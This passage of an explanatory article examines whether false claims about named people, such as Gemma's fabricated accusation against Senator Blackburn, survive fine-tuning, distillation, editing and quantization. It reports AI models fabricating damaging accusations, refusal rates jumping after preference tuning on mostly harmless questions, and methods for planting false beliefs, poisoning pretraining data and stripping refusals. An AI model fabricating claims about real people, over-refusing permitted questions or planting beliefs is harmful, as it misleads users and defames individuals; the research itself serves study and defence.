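# How false beliefs about named people survive fine-tuning, distillation and quantization

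## False beliefs about people, and how one model is made from another

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A few organisations build large general-purpose models, called foundation models, and many others adapt them. The foundation model is then the parent, and the adapted model is a derivative. A parent can give wrong information about a particular person, sometimes the same wrong information each time anyone asks, and its derivatives may or may not repeat it. No study appears to have followed a naturally occurring error about a real person through all the usual ways of making a derivative, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

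### The Gemma case

Gemma is a family of Google models whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. On 30 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had produced a serious criminal accusation against her. The accusation was false. Blackburn (2025) quotes a yes-or-no question about whether she had ever faced such an accusation. Gemma's answer was an invented story with links that led to error pages or unrelated news. At a Senate hearing the day before the letter, she had raised another false Gemma story, about the activist Robby Starbuck. (Starbuck's own suit against Google concerns an older hosted chatbot, Bard. A Delaware judge let it proceed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).) Blackburn asked Google whether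 the output came from Gemma's training data, from later fine-tuning or from something that happens when the model runs. Google's known replies don't answer that question.

On 31 October Google announced that it was taking Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where developers try its models, because non-developers had been asking it factual questions. Developers kept their access through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. VentureBeat, which reported the announcement, identified the model as Gemma 3. A week later Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, replied to the senator. In the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), Bhatia attributed the outputs to "technical issues common to large-language models" and added that trouble arises when consumers use small open models as factual assistants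 and "enter a misleading premise."

In a second letter, dated 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that Google had not contained anything. She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into "hundreds of downstream applications" and that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. Google's figures count downloads rather than people, and one developer can download a model many times. They also cover every generation of Gemma. Google's *Gemma 4*, the April 2026 announcement of a newer version, reported over 400 million downloads, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported over a billion by that August. The number of Gemma variants that developers have published is more relevant here, and both Google posts put it at more than 100,000.

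On the mechanics the senator was right. A hosted model runs on its owner's computers and everybody's questions go to it there, so one change reaches all users. When ChatGPT gave a false and damaging account of a Norwegian man, for instance, the eventual change was that ChatGPT began to search current news articles when looking for information, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) records. A downloaded model is a file on someone else's disk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible: a hosting site can take down its copy, but people who have stored or re-uploaded the file still have it, builders who use it inherit its flaws, and the original developer cannot make them install a corrected version. Leaving AI Studio closed one door to Gemma 3 and left every existing copy as it was. (Google now offers Gemma 4 in AI Studio.)

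Her other argument is weaker. Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not produce the accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that the harm was avoidable. Gemini's response suggests that Google can deploy a system that answers this question correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone could correct Gemma's weights, let alone the weights of 100,000 variants.

No published test seems to have checked whether those variants repeat the accusation. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close, on an openly documented family of models from Swiss public institutions. Before release, the developers probed the models by hand in five languages for false statements about private people. They tried to get the models to go along with a lawsuit that never existed, and to write a biography that would identify a real person but give false details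 about their life. The models almost always rejected the lawsuit, except in Serbian, and mostly declined to write the biographies. However, the paper gives no counts, and it covers the developers' own release candidates, not models that others later build from them.

### Weights, tokens and pretraining

A model's weights set how strongly each of its internal units acts on the units after it. The larger Apertus model has about 70 billion weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The first Apertus models had a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

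A model's weights get most of their content during pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This reduces the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). According to Xu and colleagues, the first Apertus models were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

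That formula does not measure whether a statement is true. Suppose an invented bridge engineer, Marek Tolvamäki, was born in Tampere, Finland, but the pretraining text contains forty pages that copy one another's mistake and give his birthplace as Brno. The procedure should then raise the probability of "Brno" after "Tolvamäki was born in". Suppose it has done so, and the parent now answers "Brno".

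### Stored, made up or planted

A wrong answer can have different causes. If the parent model repeatedly answers "Brno", however the question is worded, it has a false belief about Tolvamäki. "False belief" here describes a pattern in the model's output and implies nothing about consciousness.

A fabrication is a wrong answer the model makes up on the spot. The model has learned little or nothing about the person, but it still has to produce a next token, and a plausible answer, such as a city, is more probable than an admission of ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which three popular models were asked for the title of a named researcher's dissertation. All three answered, but none got the title or the year right.

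Some claims are planted, meaning that somebody put them into the model on purpose. One method is knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in the weights without retraining the whole model. Another is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the experimenter generates many documents that treat the claim as true (news items about Tolvamäki's Brno childhood, say) and trains the model on them. Much research relies on planting because the experimenter knows what went in and when. However, a claim planted in an afternoon may be stored differently in the weights from one that built up over months of pretraining, so results about one kind may not apply to the other.

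Repeated sampling helps to tell a false belief from a fabrication. Because software draws each token according to the probabilities, the same question can get a different answer each time. Ask for Tolvamäki's birthplace a hundred times, each in a fresh conversation. If 93 of the answers are Brno, something in the weights favours Brno heavily. If Brno comes up 14 times, Helsinki 17 and Prague 9, with the rest scattered over thirty other towns, the model is guessing. (These numbers, like Tolvamäki, are made up.)

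Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't always mean that a model has stored a claim. Many systems can run with the randomness switched off, always taking the most probable token, and then even a guess comes out the same a hundred times over. A guess can also be steady because "Marek" is a common Czech name, and a model may go from the name to a Czech city without having stored anything about this Marek. Swapping in another invented surname exposes this, since the answer stays Brno. A leading question can supply the claim itself, so the test should include neutral and open-ended wordings. Sampling can't separate a planted claim from a natural false belief, because a successfully planted claim will also give Brno 93 times. Only the model's history can settle which it is.

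By these standards, nobody has shown that the Gemma accusation was a stored belief. The public evidence is one answer to one question, and that question already contained the accusation. Bhatia's letter proposes a version of the name swap, telling the senator that she could see the same behaviour "by substituting a non-partisan name". If that is right, it suggests that the model fabricates similar accusations about almost any name it is given. But Axios quotes no counts from the letter, and repeated samples would be needed to settle the question. A derived model could inherit a stored accusation against one person, but if it inherited a tendency to fabricate, it could accuse anyone whose name a user typed in.

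### Ways of making a derivative

Builders have several ways of getting from a parent to a derivative, and Tolvamäki's false birthplace meets something different in each.

Full fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and can change any of its weights. INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, made BgGPT, a Bulgarian-first language model, from Gemma in this general way. A rail company might train the parent on 5,000 of its customer-service exchanges. None of them mentions Tolvamäki, so the training doesn't directly target the link to Brno. But the same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with ticket refunds can also disturb that link. If the builder adds documents that give Tampere as the birthplace, the training does target the link, but may not remove it completely.

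LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small added set. Where the parent has a grid of weights W, the derivative uses W + BA, in which B and A are two thin grids whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Whatever in W produces "Brno" is unchanged. BA can outweigh it, but a user who removes BA gets back the parent, which still produces "Brno".

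Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one judged better than the other, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Whether the model still gives the false answer about Tolvamäki depends on what the judges reward. Judges who cannot check a birthplace may well favour a fluent "Brno", while those who like caution will favour "I'm not sure", and a refusal may then hide the false answer. The increase in refusals can be large. Xu and colleagues measured refusals after each stage of training on a hard set of questions, most of which looked risky but were harmless. The refusal rate rose from 7.6% before DPO to 79.0% after it in the smaller model, and from 24.7% to 67.6% in the larger one. Those questions were not about named people, and some of them deserved a refusal, so the increase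 is more relevant here than the refusal rates themselves.

Distillation leaves the parent unchanged and trains another model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the parent, which is called the teacher. In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher has written. If the builder has the teacher write out 50,000 solved mathematics problems, the word "Brno" may never come up, and the student has no obvious way to pick up the claim. If the builder asks for short biographies of engineers, the student trains on the statement that Tolvamäki was born in Brno and learns it like any other sentence. The student has often had its own pretraining, so it may already give a birthplace for Tolvamäki, possibly the right one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger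 model, and distillation works even from closed models.

Logit distillation passes on more, because the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token that appears in the text. Suppose the training text correctly reads "Tolvamäki was born in Tampere", but for the last word the teacher gives Brno a probability of 0.93 and Tampere 0.02. The student is trained to match those probabilities, so it learns the teacher's error even though the sentence is true, unless the builder mixes in some ordinary training on the text itself.

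Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits, which rounds them. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, which a scaling factor spreads over the range in use. Google publishes a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 at 16 bits, along with quantized versions for home computers. The 16-bit version takes about 62 gigabytes and fits on one expensive data-centre chip; at 4 bits the same weights would take roughly 16 gigabytes. The simplest methods use no training data, so no step concerns Tolvamäki in particular. Rounding shifts all the model's probabilities slightly. A lead of 0.93 to 0.02 should usually survive that, but if the parent had Brno at 0.41 and Tampere at 0.38, rounding could reverse their order without anyone having corrected the model.

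Developers also combine these methods, for example by fine-tuning with LoRA, merging the added weights into the original ones, and then quantizing the result. A model made in several steps may come with no record of which step changed an answer.

### Four outcomes

Put the question about Tolvamäki's birthplace to the parent and then to the derivative. Given that the parent says Brno, the derivative can do one of four things:

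- It gives the same error: Brno.
- It gives the right answer: Tampere.
- It gives a different error: Prague, or Helsinki, or somewhere else.
- It gives no answer: it declines, or replies that it does not know.

Because answers vary from sample to sample, each label must be based on the answer the derivative gives most of the time and across several wordings of the question. The inheritance rate is the share of the parent's wrong answers, across many people and errors, that the derivative repeats with the same wrong content. A later section shows how to calculate it.

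A derivative with a low inheritance rate can still be inaccurate, because it may replace the parent's errors with new ones. Suppose the parent gets 100 people's birthplaces wrong and the derivative repeats 60 of those errors. Of the other 40 birthplaces, it gets 9 right, gives a new wrong answer for 19 and doesn't answer for 12. The derivative may never have learned the right answer. If the pretraining text never mentioned Tampere in connection with Tolvamäki, then weakening the link to Brno makes the model name the next most plausible city. This hardly matters for birthplaces, but it does for accusations, because someone whom the parent falsely linked to one crime is no better off when the derivative names another.

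A derivative that refuses to discuss Tolvamäki may still have weights that favour "Brno" as much as before. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from an open-weight model fairly easily, which is why Xu and colleagues ran several of their misuse tests on copies with the refusals removed, though they did not do this for their tests for false claims about private people. The derivative could therefore start answering "Brno" again after the next builder fine-tunes it for an unrelated job.

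## How a model stores and recalls a claim about a person

Researchers who study recall inside language models mostly work with true facts and small open models. Their findings probably apply to false claims too, because pretraining raises the probability of an answer such as "Brno" in the same way whether or not it is correct.

### From the name to the answer

Most language models, including Gemma and Llama, are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and don't replace it:

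vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector after the final layer. In "Marek Tolvamäki was born in", the last token is "in", so information about Tolvamäki has to move from the tokens of his name to the vector for "in".

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) recall facts. For each of these early models, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

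Recall begins at the last token of the name, where the MLPs in the early layers add attributes of the person. When GPT-J's vector for "Joe Montana" was translated back into vocabulary tokens, the top-scoring ones included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words that Wikipedia uses in passages about it. For the average of the name's starting vectors, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of the attributes.

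Next, the words that specify the question ("was born in") pass their information to the last token. In later layers, attention extracts the requested attribute from the name's vector. The researchers established this order by blocking attention at a few layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the name reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking its attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, extracted the attribute. Many of these heads stored links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so a claim may be stored in more than one place.

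A token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the vector for Tolvamäki's name does not depend on the words that follow. That vector may contain "Brno" even when the rest of the sentence is about his bridges.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find which of these vectors matter most. It runs the model on the same sentence several times:

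- In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every vector.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

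Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of how much each vector helps recover the right answer. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs contributed far more than attention, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6.

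Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle-layer MLP works like a key-value memory. When the model reads a name, the first half of the MLP produces a vector that serves as the key. A grid of weights, W, multiplies the key, and the result is the value, which carries the person's attributes. If so, it should be possible to change a fact by changing what W returns for one key. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), does this with

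W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The person's key is k, and v is the value the editor wants. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from other text, so C reflects which keys are common. W′ returns exactly v for k, and it disturbs the values for those other keys less than any other grid that returns v for k. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Meng and colleagues found k by averaging the keys from 50 short random texts that each ended in the name. They found v by searching for a vector that made the model give the new answer without much changing how it continued "[name] is a".

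Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the first number in a value stands for Brno and the second for Tampere. W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Tolvamäki's key is k = (1, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), which means Brno. The editor wants v = (0, 1), which means Tampere. Suppose the other text contains the key (1, 0) four times, for people who really were born in Brno, and the key (0, 1) once. C then has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1).

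- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
- v − Wk = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−1, 1) / 1.25 = (−0.8, 0.8).
- Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (−0.2, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8).
- Adding this to W gives W′, with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8).

Now W′k = (0, 1), so the model's answer for Tolvamäki is Tampere. People with the key (1, 0) get (0.8, 0.2), so their answer is still Brno. If the formula had treated all keys as equally common, they would have got (0.5, 0.5), a tie. The weighting protects this common key but disturbs the rare key (0, 1) more. The rare key returned (0, 0) before the edit and now returns (−0.8, 0.8), instead of the (−0.5, 0.5) it would have returned without the weighting.

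In a test of 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer to the targeted question 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME's update to Mamba, which is not a transformer.

This success does not prove that tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing found where facts are stored, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding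 the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same vector. A strong new contribution at layer 6 can outweigh an old one from layer 17 without removing it. A model that now answers "Tampere" may therefore still contain the link to Brno, which is one reason to ask how long an edit lasts under later fine-tuning. A builder also can't protect or delete a claim just by finding where tracing shows the strongest effect.

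### Known and unknown names

Models also have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in Gemma 2, one generation before the Gemma model in the Blackburn case. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's vectors into many components that people can often interpret. They asked the model about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name component, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name component.

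These components affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown names. When they amplified the unknown-name component, the model declined to answer almost every time, and when they removed that component from the weights, it declined much less often. Amplifying the known-name component reduced refusals slightly. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1. The unknown-name component also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with the extraction step. Fine-tuning may weaken the same attention.

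The signal shows only that the model recognizes the name, not that it has reliable information about the person. Forty web pages might well be enough for the model to recognize "Tolvamäki", and it would then give the false birthplace "Brno" as readily as a true one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked which sport Batkin plays in the chat format, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" components is active by default, and components for familiar names suppress it. The name Michael Jordan activated the familiar-name components, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers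 artificially activated these components for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

A model can give a false answer when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had activated some of the familiar-name components, though more weakly than Jordan's, and they held back the "can't answer" group. The model then produced a plausible answer for someone in his field. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name components strongly enough, it declined to answer about Karpathy too.

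A false accusation could arise in the same way. A politician's name may be familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model has stored nothing about the matter. That would fit Gemma's answer about Senator Blackburn, but nobody seems to have traced that answer.

The Haiku evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their interventions had to be strong. Activating the unknown-name components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so they have found only part of the mechanism. They also show only one sampled answer about Karpathy, so we can't tell whether the model was guessing or had a stable false link between him and that paper.

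### The reversal curse

In the experiments described so far, the question contains the person's name, but a user can also give the claim and ask whom it fits. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer with A when the question gives B.

"The Reversal Curse" describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each statement had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the name came first in training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time, but it never gave the right name for a description, and it rated the right name no more probable than a random one. When the description came first, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description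 0.1% of the time. More data and other model sizes made no difference. Models easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they store in their weights during training.

The researchers found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is less direct because the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on.

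Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" adjusts the weights so that the name leads to the film, but the film need not lead to the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training in one direction only, the transformer gives every candidate name the same score on the reverse question. The paper also reports a simple remedy. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which reveal nothing about whom Alice married, raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to about 50%.

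For newly taught facts, the curse was still there in 2026. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, gave a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 ordinary next-token training on facts that included invented celebrities. It scored close to 0% on the reversals, even though the training showed many other facts in both orders. A method that hides part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it raised the celebrity score to 45.0%, but the score fell to 0% if the name was never among the hidden parts. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that it had stored them as separate entries. (The tests could have missed a more complicated link.)

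Other researchers have changed the data or the design of the model. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to the way transformers represent concepts, and their new model design overcomes it without reversed data. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found some success at reversal even with ordinary fine-tuning when the facts were part of a larger structure of knowledge.

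The reversal curse is much milder for facts that large models picked up in pretraining, where popular facts tend to appear in both orders. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing detail. They then asked about the fact without the passage. GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models had often stored the link but failed to recall it when asked an open question.

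Obscure facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. If false facts behave like these true ones, an error about a little-known person could be stored in the weights but appear only in answers to some questions. A model might say that Tolvamäki was born in Brno but leave him out when a user asks for engineers from Brno, or the other way round. A derivative could therefore pass a test that asks in one direction and still repeat the error when asked in the other.

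### Before and after post-training

A pretrained model, or base model, only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by post-training, which usually means fine-tuning on example conversations followed by preference tuning. Comparing the two versions therefore means comparing a parent model with its derivative.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using a variant of causal tracing. They took pairs of sentences such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and copied vectors from the true sentence into the false one to see which copies moved the model's output from "false" towards "true". For Llama, the maps of these effects in the base model and the official chat model had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

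Those maps are coarse averages over many statements, so two models could have the same map and still make different claims about Tolvamäki. Swapping vectors between models gives stronger evidence. Vectors from the base model almost always worked when the researchers put them into the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had evidently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

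The internal difference between true and false statements also survived fine-tuning. A detector built on Llama's base model worked about as well on the chat model as one built on the chat model itself. On statements about inventors, the set closest to claims about named people, the base model's detector scored 92.2% and the chat model's scored 88.7%.

Post-training changed refusals much more. Llama's chat model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. Removing the internal direction that drives its refusals cut this to 1%, but removing the corresponding direction found in the base model only cut it to 95%. Post-training also changes how confident models are, but Du and colleagues could not explain how, because the neurons they suspected were much the same before and after.

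Most of the facts in this study concern cities, numbers and translations, and its refusals concern dangerous requests, so the Gemma 2 work is more relevant to refusals about unfamiliar people. Ferrando and colleagues found their known-name and unknown-name components with tools trained only on the base model, yet the components controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Further training can then change the strength of that connection.

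This implies that a claim stored in the parent should persist in a derivative if post-training doesn't involve that claim, while the readiness to guess should rise or fall depending on the post-training examples. Suppose the rail company's 5,000 customer-service exchanges always contain a confident answer. The company's derivative should still give Brno as Tolvamäki's birthplace, and it may now also give birthplaces for people about whom the parent would have declined to answer. This prediction would be wrong if such training erased stored claims as easily as it changes refusals.

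## Fine-tuning on other material

The results of Du and colleagues suggest that the rail company's derivative will still give Brno as Tolvamäki's birthplace. Researchers have tested such predictions directly by planting false claims in a model, training it on other material, and checking whether the claims remained.

### Planted claims after unrelated training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted false claims in pretraining data and tuned the models afterwards, which is the order in which a natural error arises. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on data that was 0.1% planted material. This material included 50 false factual comparisons, a few of them about historical people, such as the claim that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on example conversations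 and preference tuning with DPO. For each comparison, they checked whether a model gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one, using wordings it had not trained on. After both kinds of tuning, the models still favoured the false statements more often than models pretrained on clean data did.

However, the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, far more than forty copied web pages about a bridge engineer would contain. The pretraining was also only about 5% as long as a full run. And a model can rank one statement above another without ever generating it unprompted.

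Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, proposed that copyright holders hide an invented fact in their documents, then look for it in a model to find out whether its developer trained on those documents. Their main example is Heritage Pie, a fictitious dish supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 documents about the pie.

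To see whether the model had absorbed the claim, they measured its loss on the planted statement. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, so a low loss means that the model finds the statement probable. They compared it with the losses on 1,000 control statements, which gave the pie other countries and ingredients:

z = (loss on the planted statement − mean loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the control losses

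A z-score near 0 means the model assigns Argentina and pheasant no higher a probability than a random alternative. The control losses roughly follow a bell curve, so a model that had never seen the claim would score below −1.7 only about 5% of the time. The same test would work for Tolvamäki. If "Tolvamäki was born in Brno" had a loss of 1.1, and the same sentence with other towns had a mean loss of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the z-score would be (1.1 − 4.3) / 0.8 = −4.0.

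After the continued pretraining, the score for Heritage Pie was −5.374. Cui and colleagues then gave the model instruction tuning, which here meant one pass through TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with answers. The score was still −4.6. (The change does not mean that the model lost a seventh of the claim, because the spread of the control losses can change too.)

The z-score shows only how the claim ranks against the alternatives. A claim can rank first and still be too improbable for the model to state, so Cui and colleagues also asked the tuned model about the pie, repeating the questions 100 times with different random seeds. It gave the planted answer 76.5% of the time, averaged across the four details. For a named person, a tester would also need to repeat the test with a different surname, to rule out a guess based on "Marek".

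This is good evidence that a short course of question-and-answer training leaves a recently planted claim in place. It is weaker evidence about Tolvamäki, because nothing else in OLMo's training data gave Heritage Pie a different country of origin, whereas some pages may give Tampere as his birthplace. OLMo was also trained on the claim about the pie just before the fine-tuning began.

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly models forgot false claims, mostly using PaLM-8B, an early Google model. They wrote five paragraph-length false claims that contradicted common knowledge, generated 200 wordings of each, and mixed one claim at a time into fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. They then removed the claim and continued training on Alpaca. Forgetting was fast at first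 but levelled off, and a model trained on a claim as few as ten times could still fill in some of its key words 10,000 steps later. Sun and colleagues estimated that such claims last for tens of thousands of steps. They found similar persistence in models of 128 million to 24 billion weights and with two other fine-tuning datasets.

A step is one update of the weights. Most runs used only two examples per step, so 10,000 steps covered 20,000 examples. For the rail company, that would be four passes through its data.

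A claim's content affected how long it lasted. The model forgot sooner when Sun and colleagues used the same key words in a plausible paragraph or scrambled the original paragraph. If this holds for people, a shocking accusation that clashes with everything else a model has stored about someone could outlast a dull mistake about a birthplace. But that is a large extrapolation from five claims on subjects such as when mammals first appeared.

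The study also suggests why unrelated training does so little damage to a learned claim. Sun and colleagues compared the total change in the weights from learning a claim with the total change from Alpaca training. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles, was 0.003. Alpaca training therefore hardly moved the weights along the direction they had moved when the model learned the claim. By comparison, the changes from two separate blocks of training on the same claim had a similarity of 0.88.

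Pruning the weight changes during training could erase the claims. Every 500 steps, this method kept only the largest changes to the weights and undid the rest. When it undid 85% of the changes, almost nothing of the claims was left, while the Alpaca training was largely unaffected. The method can keep a claim out during training, but it requires the weights from before the model learned the claim. Someone who downloads a parent model that already contains the error doesn't have those weights.

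### Later evidence from ordinary post-training

The planted claims come from small studies of models that are now old. Later work covers more models, though it mostly follows true facts.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 derivatives with their parents, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. A model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same overall score as before, so they sorted the questions into those both models got right, those only the parent got right, those only the derivative got right, and those both got wrong.

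The questions were multiple choice, so some of the changes were luck. If a model either has the answer or guesses evenly among k options, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is the accuracy before post-training and b the accuracy after it. The first factor is the share of questions that the parent guessed correctly. With four options, and accuracy falling from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 0.067 × 0.3 = 0.02, so 2% of the questions would go from right to wrong even if the model had forgotten nothing.

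After correcting for chance, Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. The models forgot most on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved mainly in mathematics. They think the gains came largely from better use of what the parent model had already stored. That gives little reason to expect that ordinary post-training will happen to correct a false birthplace.

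The questions that a model got wrong both before and after fine-tuning are the ones that could show whether old errors persist, but Harmon and colleagues do not separate repeated wrong answers from new ones. A derivative that still answers Brno and one that has switched to Prague both count as wrong twice, so the study can't be used to calculate an inheritance rate.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned a much newer model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to assert false versions of facts that it had right. The researchers then used a probe, a simple detector that scores how true a statement appears from the model's internal vectors, to measure how far the original fact still outranked the false one. The margin that survived varied from fact to fact, and models that kept more of it tended to be more misaligned. So training a model to assert a new claim can leave the older one well represented. If direct contradiction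 can fail to remove a claim, fine-tuning on a few thousand messages about ticket refunds seems unlikely to remove one. The comparison isn't exact, because a true fact probably has much more support in pretraining than the claim about Brno had from Tolvamäki's forty pages.

### New errors about people the parent had right

Fine-tuning can also create errors that the parent model did not have. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 on examples that were all true.

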